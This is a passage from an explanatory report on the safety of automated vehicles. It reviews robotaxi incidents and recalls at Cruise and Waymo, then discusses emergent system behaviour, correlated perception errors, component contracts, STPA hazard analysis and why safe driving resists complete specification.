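- **1.8 seconds after:** The car stops, then moves off again about a twentieth of a second later.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. It concluded that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted fast enough to avoid hitting the woman, although immediate braking when she landed in the robotaxi's lane would have prevented the collision. Koopman objects that the danger was visible earlier. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

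The dragging resulted from a function meant to reduce risk. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), one part of the software detected collisions and selected a response, often pulling over out of traffic. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over when it should have stayed still. The car's body partly blocked its lidar's view of the woman, so the software misjudged her position. The software then stopped the car early because a wheel was slipping against her legs, but it did not recognise that a person was there. Without the early stop, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

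The triggering condition was a person low on the ground in the car's path. The software's inability to locate her was a performance insufficiency. The car was also allowed to move after hitting something that might be a person, before anyone had established where that person was, which looks more like an insufficiency of specification. Carmakers call the result of such a pullover a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop. Reaching that stop can be dangerous.

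The robotaxi's map also contained an ordinary error, so the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so quickly.

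Cruise's managers failed to point out the dragging in their meetings with regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the updated version would have kept the car still.

NHTSA had meanwhile been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation because the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and Cruise had gone out of business. It did not decide whether the cars were cautious enough. The recall also did not address accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk, the pre-impact behaviour that Koopman criticised most.

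### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed down for such buses, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two software features. An older one kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The other, released on 20 August, was a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

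A stopped school bus was the triggering condition. The specification was insufficient because it did not ensure that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way. Since the behaviour appeared only after a software change, one could also call it a systematic fault that Waymo's testing had missed. US recall law does not require anyone to decide which classification is correct, and Waymo filed the problem as a defect.

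The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated.

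That cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

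A person made the immediate mistake, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car past a school bus. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that they could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts.

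The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Response times lengthened and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Such a system can break down suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute they keep up, but at twelve the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front, even though each car is still following its instructions correctly.

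Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews at two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. The SFMTA acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut,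 and it reports no injury caused by the delays.

The triggering condition was that many traffic signals were dark at the same time. The insufficiency was that the arrangement relied on people without ensuring that enough would be available. The case fits awkwardly within ISO 21448, which defines a hazard by the behaviour of a vehicle. Waiting at a junction is a nuisance when one car does it, but can obstruct a city's emergency services when dozens do.

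Ordinary technical and organisational problems may also have contributed. The power cut knocked out cellular networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo attributes the slow responses to the number of requests. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

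Waymo has since created an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now notify its cars that a region has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. The company sees no safety issue for the regulator to address. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that operators write in consultation with the city and test in joint exercises.

### Floods and road works, 2026

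Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that a car entering such water can go out of control. The sensors and the software that interprets their data worked, but there was an insufficiency in the car's response. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years.

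Waymo had no improved software ready, so on the day of the incident it narrowed the operational design domain, keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

The other recall concerned motorway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned road works. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both.

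Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Waymo lists no collisions in the recall filing.

### Common features and the limits of the evidence

In most of these cases the software had detected the relevant object or condition. It tracked the woman in Tempe as an object, stopped for the school buses, identified the dark signals and detected the flood. The weaknesses were mainly in predicting what would happen next, ranking conflicting aims, or relying on people to step in. Better sensors alone would therefore have helped little, except perhaps in the Cruise accident and the construction zones.

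Several of the dangerous behaviours were sensible precautions against one hazard but increased another. Uber suppressed braking to prevent needless emergency stops, and Cruise's cars pulled over to clear the road. Waymo's cars moved on to avoid obstructing buses, and waited at dark signals to avoid crossing them wrongly.

Correcting the identified cause did not always remove the hazard. After Waymo changed its software for school buses, a remote worker's wrong answer led to the same result. After the company responded to the problem with closed ramps in Phoenix, its cars entered construction zones in California for a different reason.

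The same pattern occurs outside road transport. Bloomfield and Rushby list the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software among failures caused by unforeseen interactions between working parts. They acknowledge that a component fault triggered some of the failures on their list.

These cases are too few to establish how common such accidents are. They came to light because they were severe, because a school district or a city complained, or because US law required a company to file a recall. Waymo appears most often, but without comparable figures for distance driven and for other companies, that is no evidence that its cars are less safe. The companies wrote or commissioned most of the accounts. Koopman recommends assuming the two reports on the Cruise accident present the company as favourably as possible. The NTSB's Tempe investigation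 is the most independent and detailed source, but it concerns a prototype from 2018.

The well-documented accidents in Tempe and San Francisco are each enough to refute the idea that a car is safe whenever its parts work. Estimating the remaining risk is much harder. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise concluded that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate spans a factor of ten and covers only a weakness that an accident had already revealed.

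## Irreducible complexity and the behaviour of the whole system

Engineers give two reasons why a car can be dangerous even when all its parts work. One is that driving is irreducibly complex, meaning that some of its complexity comes from the task and its environment, and better design cannot remove it without changing the task. The other is that safety is a property of the whole vehicle in traffic, so checking each part separately cannot establish it. The two claims often appear together, but either could be true without the other.

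### Essential and accidental complexity

The first claim goes back to Brooks (1986), who distinguished in *No Silver Bullet* between the essential difficulties of software, which are inherent in what it has to do, and the accidental ones, which come from the way people currently produce it. A programmer who writes in machine code has to keep track of registers and disk channels that have nothing to do with the problem. High-level languages removed most of that work, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Programmers still had to decide what the program should do in each case.

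Brooks concluded that better tools have a limited effect. If accidental work takes up half of all effort, eliminating it only doubles output. For a tenfold gain, accidental work would have to take up nine-tenths of all effort.

He also explained why simplified models work well in physics but often fail for software. Physicists could ignore details that were not essential to the phenomenon, but in software the details are often essential, and a model without them no longer describes the problem. For example, a traffic model in which people cross only at crosswalks cannot represent the fatal crash in Tempe, where the woman who died was crossing outside one.

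Some of the complexity is arbitrary because software has to conform to institutions and interfaces that other people designed. Brooks wrote that this complexity "cannot be simplified out by any redesign of the software alone". For example, a state could make the rules for stopped school buses easier for machines to follow by fitting every bus with a radio beacon, but that would change the environment rather than the car.

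Accidental complexity can also kill people. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed, and Uber's radar used the same frequencies as the radar of Volvo's emergency brake. Driving required neither of these designs, and Uber later kept the history and left Volvo's brake switched on. A claim that complexity is irreducible therefore has to be checked separately for each weakness.

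### The environment, the task and the learned system

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares five machines to show where the difficulty comes from. A thermostat reads one temperature and switches between two modes. An automatic train shuttle handles more data, but all of it is numerical. A chess robot has a hard planning problem, but it can see the whole board and the rules never change. A football robot must also react in real time to moving players. A self-driving car faces an unpredictable number of other road users, under traffic rules that Sifakis calls "dynamic and hard to formalize". Only the car has all the difficulties he lists: interpreting ambiguous sensor data, seeing and controlling only part of its surroundings, choosing between conflicting goals, planning, and adapting to uncertainty.

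In a companion paper, *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018) describes the degree of autonomy as the product of three factors: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission, and the absence of human intervention. Designers can reduce any of them, but they give something up each time.

Developers can simplify a system's environment by keeping the system out of part of it. A shuttle is manageable largely because its builders gave it its own track. Waymo did something similar on a small scale when it kept its cars off faster roads at times of flood risk. A taxi service that promises to go anywhere in any weather cannot do this. Other people also adapt their behaviour to automated cars, as Burton and colleagues point out, so the cars change the environment their designers studied.

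Tasks also vary in difficulty. Burton and McDermid use the term "systematic task complexity" for the difficulty of modelling everything that matters to a function and the scenarios in which it operates. Warning a driver about speed limits is much simpler in this sense than recognising pedestrians for automated city driving. They expect that engineers will only ever be able to compare the complexity of tasks, not measure it on an absolute scale. A manufacturer can choose an easier function or leave the hard decisions to a driver, but the car then cannot do the job of a driverless taxi.

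The case for irreducibility is weakest for the learned system. A network's millions of weights come from the method used to build it, so their opacity would be accidental, in Brooks's terms, if engineers could build an equally good recogniser that people understand. There is no obvious way to do this. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, noted that simple handmade rules rarely work for camera images, and that all but one of the entries on a public leaderboard for 3D object detection were deep networks. However, they also built a lidar detector that was easier to interpret. Engineers may therefore be able to remove some of the opacity, though not the variety in how pedestrians look.

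### Emergence

Whole-system behaviour, sometimes called gestalt behaviour, is how a system acts in its environment, and it cannot be worked out by examining the parts separately. For example, a traffic jam can form on a motorway without an accident or roadworks when each driver brakes a little for the car in front and the combined effect stops the traffic.

Burton and McDermid call a system complex if its behaviours emerge from interactions between its parts and nobody would predict them "based on knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone". Even a small system can be complex. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Shapes travel across the grid, although the cells stay in place and the rules don't include movement.

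The rules of the Game of Life determine every future state, and anyone can find those states by running the program, so "would not be predicted" in the definition can only mean that people would not foresee the behaviour by inspecting the rules. McDermid and colleagues class the unsafe behaviour of the Boeing 737 MAX as an emergent property of a system that included the pilots, but they think a simulation in which pilots responded to failures could have revealed it. Emergence is therefore a reason to test the whole system, because such tests may reveal behaviour that people would not foresee.

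For a car, the whole system includes the road and the traffic on it. When the car brakes, the driver behind reacts, which changes the scene the car has to interpret next. Analysts also have to decide how much of the surroundings to include in the system. To foresee the danger in the San Francisco power cut, they would have had to include the rest of the fleet, the remote staff and the fire service.

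### How complexity leads to uncertainty

Burton and McDermid trace a chain of causes from complexity to accidents. It starts with an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. These widen the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend and what the specification says, and create three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Specification uncertainty** concerns what counts as safe behaviour, how much risk is tolerable, and whether the description of the operating conditions covers everything that matters.
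- **Technical uncertainty** concerns how the components will perform, for example when they meet something new or respond differently to similar inputs.
- **Assurance uncertainty** concerns whether the safety argument and its evidence are complete and valid.

One kind of uncertainty leads to another. If engineers cannot measure a detector's performance precisely, they also lose confidence in any safety argument that relies on it. If they are unsure what safe behaviour is, the argument may be sound and still support the wrong claim. These uncertainties eventually lead to what Burton and McDermid call systemic failure, unless measures taken during design or operation prevent it.

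The Tempe accident fits this scheme, with weaknesses in Uber's specification, its classifier and its supervision of operators. But Burton and colleagues applied an earlier version of the model to Tempe after investigators had established the causes, so this was a weak test of it, and nobody has shown that the model predicts accidents. Burton and colleagues also say the real relationships are subtler than a linear chain of causes and effects.

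It may be more useful for deciding who should act. Under a regulatory scheme that Burton and McDermid discuss, a regulator compares the accident rates of cars on the road with a target. If one manufacturer exceeds the target, the regulator works with that company to reduce its assurance uncertainty. If all manufacturers do equally badly, the regulator may conclude that the specifications are at fault and revise the rules.

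### Why verified parts do not make a verified whole

The second claim, that engineers cannot establish safety part by part, rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers verify a part against its own specification, on certain assumptions about the inputs it will receive.
2. Whether a car is safe depends on how the whole vehicle behaves among other road users.
3. That behaviour depends on facts that the specifications of the parts do not contain, such as how long an error lasts, whether two parts err at the same moment, and how other people react.
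4. Engineers have no general method for deriving the behaviour of the whole from the specifications of the parts.

Verifying every part therefore does not show that the car is safe. Few engineers would dispute the first premise, and the second matches ISO's definition of a hazard.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, put the third premise into symbols. Let W be the objects that are really on the road and E the error in what the car perceives. The planning software, DP, receives W + E and produces the response R:

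R = DP(W + E)

Safety is a property of R. Someone who measures only E cannot tell whether R is safe, because one planner may tolerate an error that causes another to crash. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore hold that the adequacy of perception and planning can only be judged in combination.

The usual scores for detectors don't account for how the planner uses the detections. A typical benchmark counts an object as detected if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 70% for a car or 50% for a pedestrian. The benchmark averages over all objects, so a parked van across the street counts as much as a child in front of the bumper. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian lowers the score even if the car brakes correctly either way.

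The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Sifakis wrote in 2018 that inferring the properties of a whole system from those of its parts was a largely open problem that urgently needed work. If engineers solved it for one car, the conclusion would no longer apply to that car. Verifying parts is still worthwhile even if the argument holds, since a single bad part can make the whole system unsafe.

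### A detector that misses one frame in a hundred

The specification of a part can leave much of its behaviour open. For example, if a detector examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, that rate alone does not determine how often it will miss the pedestrian for a full second.

Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of frames and processes ten frames a second. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the person for a whole second is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If misses always come together, so that the detector sees the person in all ten frames or in none, the chance is 1 in 100, even though the error rate per frame is the same.

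Intermediate cases are closer to the second answer than one might expect. If a missed image is followed by another miss with probability *q*, the chance of missing ten in a row is 0.01 × *q*⁹.

| Chance that one miss follows another | Chance of missing a full second | Cases per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ | practically none |
| 50% | 1 in 51,200 | 20 |
| 90% | about 1 in 260 | 3,900 |
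| Misses always last the whole second | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that each encounter with a pedestrian lasts one second.

Real detectors are far from the first row. Motro and Ghosh explain that detections at neighbouring moments are highly correlated, because the same object in the same surroundings produces nearly the same input. In one of their examples, a lidar detector lost a distant black car for three time steps, probably because black surfaces absorb the laser light. Suppose the tracking software had calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed. If it assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, that probability falls to 11% after three misses, even though the car is still there. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh tested this change with three different detectors on recorded traffic, and tracking improved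 notably with each.

The cause of an error determines whether it persists. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface are not independent because the surface stays the same throughout the encounter. The argument must therefore include an explicit formula that links errors in single images to dangerous sequences of errors.

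The number of consecutive misses that is dangerous depends on the rest of the car. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker retains the vehicle through eight consecutive misses and drops it at the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker's memory protects well against isolated misses, which were never very dangerous, but much less against persistent ones. With *q* at 90%, the chance of missing the vehicle in every image of a given run of 14 is still about 1 in 390.

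Piazzoni and colleagues studied how perception errors affect driving by replacing the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that produced errors on demand. In a simulator, the car followed another vehicle towards a red light while the model hid that vehicle from the planner for varying lengths of time. They designed the tests so that they could change the share of time the vehicle was hidden separately from the average length of the gaps, because one long loss of track may matter more than the average error.

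Engineers can write such patterns into a specification. SMIRK's team required that, in 99% of runs of five images, the recogniser miss at most one image per run. The recogniser could still meet this requirement if it missed all five images in the remaining 1% of runs.

### Replacing the modules with one network

If the problems arise between modules, one response is to remove the modules. An end-to-end driving system learns to map sensor data directly to steering or a planned path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that turned a 30-by-32-pixel road image and laser range data into a steering direction.

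The main advantage of end-to-end training is that it can optimise every part of the system for good driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers often tune separate perception modules for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Modules also discard information when they pass on their results. A detector that outputs only a box and the label "pedestrian" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone. An end-to-end system can learn to pass on whatever helps it drive. Combining modules can also make the system easier to maintain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, and recommends fewer, larger models.

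The main drawback of an end-to-end system is that engineers can't check intermediate results. When a modular car hits something, they can look up whether the detector picked up the object and what the planner did with the detector's output. Kapse notes that bad decisions by a pure end-to-end system are hard to trace to their cause, and that such systems need large and varied training data. With no modules, there are also no component requirements to verify. Burton and McDermid deliberately left end-to-end learning out of their 2023 proposals because it would raise too many open questions.

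Even a car with a single software component has behaviour that emerges from its interaction with the road and other traffic. A network that imitates human drivers learns from the situations those drivers got into. If it drifts slightly off course, it enters a situation that is rare in its training data and is likely to make a larger mistake. Guan and colleagues give this as one reason why two common kinds of test disagree. An open-loop test compares the network's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the network drive, so its actions affect the situations it meets next. A good score on the open-loop test does not guarantee a good score on the closed-loop test.

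Current systems mostly combine the two designs. Guan and colleagues note that many end-to-end systems still represent objects, maps and predicted movements internally, but train these representations together to improve the final plan. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end but also has it output objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Separate onboard software uses such outputs to check each planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that both companies now rely on models trained end to end.

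Waymo nevertheless presents its checking layer as a decisive difference. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models "still hallucinate" and a car cannot start again after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Waymo's model also passes learned numerical codes, called embeddings, from one part to another, so an engineer who sees a correct list of objects cannot assume that the model based its path on that list. The checking layer is also partly AI, so it needs its own safety argument.

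A single network may also make some questions easier to ask. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies mathematical verification to the step from camera image to steering command in poor visibility, with no modules in between.

### Contracts between components

Engineers who keep separate components can try to use contracts to supply what is missing according to the fourth premise. A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that certain assumptions hold. When combining components, engineers check that each one's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions, and that all the guarantees together imply the requirement on the whole vehicle.

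Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its detector's contract might require it, in clear weather, to report any such obstacle within half a second of the obstacle coming within 80 metres. The car covers 10 metres in that time, so the braking system can rely on a report at 70 metres. The braking system's contract might require it to stop the car in time, given a report at 70 metres and a road on which the car can slow by at least 3 metres per second every second. At that rate, the car needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, to stop. The two contracts are compatible, and the car stops before the obstacle.

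The two contracts also expose a gap that a detection rate alone would not have revealed. Neither covers braking on ice, where the car slows by only 2 metres per second every second, so someone has to make the car drive more slowly or keep it off icy roads.

A contract's value depends on its guarantees and its list of assumptions. Nobody can promise that a learned detector will always report an obstacle within half a second, so the guarantee has to be a probability. Engineers then need to know how errors cluster, as in the example of missed frames. The linking formula in *The missing link* partly addresses this by bounding the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single images.

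Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to deal with. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a project from the 1990s in which David Garlan and colleagues built a system from components designed for reuse. The developers had documented the components in good faith, but the components' message formats did not match, and several had been written to run the program's main event loop, which only one can do. In a recent case from a semiconductor plant, an engineer changed data that his component collected for internal use and found that other teams depended on it. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble, because users who had compensated for it now overcompensated. Shaw concludes that complete interfaces are harder to develop and enforce than they look.

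*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to use data to define interfaces for learned components, so that each module can be approved separately. It predicts that the current approach will reach its limits in fully autonomous cars because of circular reasoning. The reasoning would be circular, for instance, if the car chose its path based on what it had seen and chose where to look based on its path. Contracts therefore weaken the fourth premise without refuting it. They can establish that a car is safe under the stated assumptions, but engineers must still find out whether the list of assumptions is complete.

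### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone could complete such a list for certain technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident in which several small problems combine. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. Coupling is tight when one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He added that safety devices can make matters worse by creating further interactions.

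Automated driving has both features to some extent. Cruise's car hit the woman less than a second after she landed in its lane. In Tempe, two safety functions interfered with each other, and Uber switched one of them off. But coupling depends partly on design. A slower car has more time to react, and a fleet with spare remote staff can handle a sudden rise in requests.

The historical record is more encouraging than Perrow's theory might suggest. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid and colleagues find that long-term management and regulation have steadily reduced accident rates in some industries, although they warn that complexity is now growing faster than engineering methods can cope with. These reductions do not contradict Perrow, who predicted that accidents would happen but not how often. Without a predicted rate, his theory is hard to test and of little help in deciding whether a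 car is safe enough.

### System-theoretic hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts that accidents arise from interactions but thinks analysts can find many of the dangerous ones in advance. Older methods focus on failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part can fail and trace the consequences. In a fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts treat safety as a control problem and look for ways a command could be dangerous even if nothing has failed. The method has four steps, applied here to the remote staff who advise driverless taxis.

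1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses include injury to a child. One hazard is a car that passes a school bus while children may be crossing. Another is a stationary car that blocks an ambulance.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Remote staff tell a car whether it may proceed, the car's software commands the motor and brakes, and cameras send images back to the staff. Managers above them decide how many people are on duty.
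3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts consider four ways in which each command could be dangerous, as in the table below.
4. **Find out how each could happen.** An agent might wrongly believe that a bus has its lights off because the image is unclear. Staff might fail to answer because a power cut has made hundreds of cars ask at once. Neither explanation requires a broken part.

| The command "you may proceed" is ... | Possible result |
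|---|---|
| not given when needed | Cars stand at dark signals and block emergency vehicles |
| given when it is unsafe | A car passes a school bus with its stop arms out |
| given too late | The junction was clear when the agent looked, but a pedestrian has since stepped out |
| in force for too long | A car uses an old permission after a bus has started flashing its lights |

Analysts turn the results into design constraints. For example, they might require that a single answer from a remote worker can never release a car that has stopped for a school bus. The first two rows match the events in San Francisco and Austin, but a table like this is easy to fill in after the incidents.

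Evidence on how well STPA finds hazards in advance is mixed. Leveson and John Thomas, who are promoting their own method, write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They also report cases in which only STPA identified the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know had occurred. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which is closely related to SMIRK, and reported in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019) that the two gave similar results. Neither kind of comparison can measure the number of hazards missed by all the methods.

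ISO 21448 includes an example of STPA for a motorway driving function. Burton and McDermid consider the method promising, but observe that the car industry has so far applied it mainly to the technology and its human operators, leaving out managers and regulators. They add that any such analysis is limited by the model it is based on. If the analysts of a robotaxi service leave the city's emergency dispatchers out of their diagram, even careful work in the later steps will not reveal that a fire crew may be waiting on hold.

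## Why safe behaviour resists complete specification

To turn a hazard analysis into requirements, an analyst who finds that a remote worker's permission can arrive too late must still decide how much delay is acceptable, and whether the limit should be the same at a quiet junction as outside a school. The result is usually a semantic gap between what people want from the car and what the written requirements contain.

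### Three causes of the semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the gap to the environment, the system itself and the transfer of decisions to the machine. Burton and McDermid later started from the same three causes in their account of how complexity leads to accidents.

A city street contains road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and new kinds of vehicle will join them over time. Burton and colleagues consider it impossible to specify such an environment completely. The car is also hard to describe. It needs several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses, and it needs software to reconcile their readings. Engineers cannot specify what the car should do when its camera and radar readings conflict unless they know how those readings can conflict.

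Transferring decisions from the driver to the machine matters because a driver fills gaps in the specification. An ordinary cruise control's specification does not cover ambulances, since the driver deals with them. Without a driver, engineers have to specify what a driver would have done, even in situations that offer no completely safe option. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) treats this cause of incomplete specification as reflecting ambiguity in the task itself, because the machine lacks the driver's understanding of context.

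Burton and colleagues acknowledge that developers of any complex system struggle to write a specification that matches what they intend. Developers can narrow this gap the same way they reduce complexity, by requiring the car to do less.

The specification of a driverless car has to cover how the car should classify the objects around it and how it should respond to them. These are separate problems. A perfect definition of a pedestrian does not determine how much room the car should leave when passing one. Even a perfect rule for passing distance is useless if the car mistakes pedestrians for road signs.

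### Saying what a pedestrian is

A complete specification determines exactly one correct output for every permitted input, while a partial one only rules out some outputs. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that perception allows only partial specifications. Cars move in a human world, so they must recognise human categories such as "pedestrian". There is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples.

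Salay and Czarnecki illustrate this with two conditions for identifying a pedestrian. The first is that anything upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. This is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind an object. The second is that a pedestrian must be less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. This is necessary and rules out lamp posts, but it is not sufficient because dogs also meet it. The detector has to classify anything that meets the height limit but not the description of the body without a rule.

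Even the height limit is a judgement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had used nine feet a year earlier, and a performer on stilts can exceed either figure.

A legislator could make "pedestrian" less vague by defining it, for instance, as any person outside a vehicle. That would settle some cases, such as whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts, but it would not help software recognise pedestrians in an array of pixels. A rule that defines pedestrians by their legs, arms and heads would also need definitions of "leg", "arm" and "head", and nobody can define those completely either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. It is the stronger half of their argument because it remains even when everyone agrees on what "pedestrian" means.

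Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" more precisely than "detect pedestrians", and can program it using lidar or radar. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so the stricter requirement can sometimes replace the vague one. The replacement fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated the share of ISO 26262's recommended software verification and testing methods that engineers could still apply without a specification. They weighted each method by the strength of the recommendation.

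| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an opaque implementation | 26% | 97% |

A learned pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an implementation that people can read, so its shares can be no higher than 26% and 52%.

### What partial specifications can do

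Partial specifications are still worth writing. One useful kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should not change the output. If a detector recognises a pedestrian, it should still do so when the same figure appears a few pixels further to the right. Other constraints come from context. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. Engineers can use such constraints to check training data, guide training, test the finished network and reject implausible outputs on the road.

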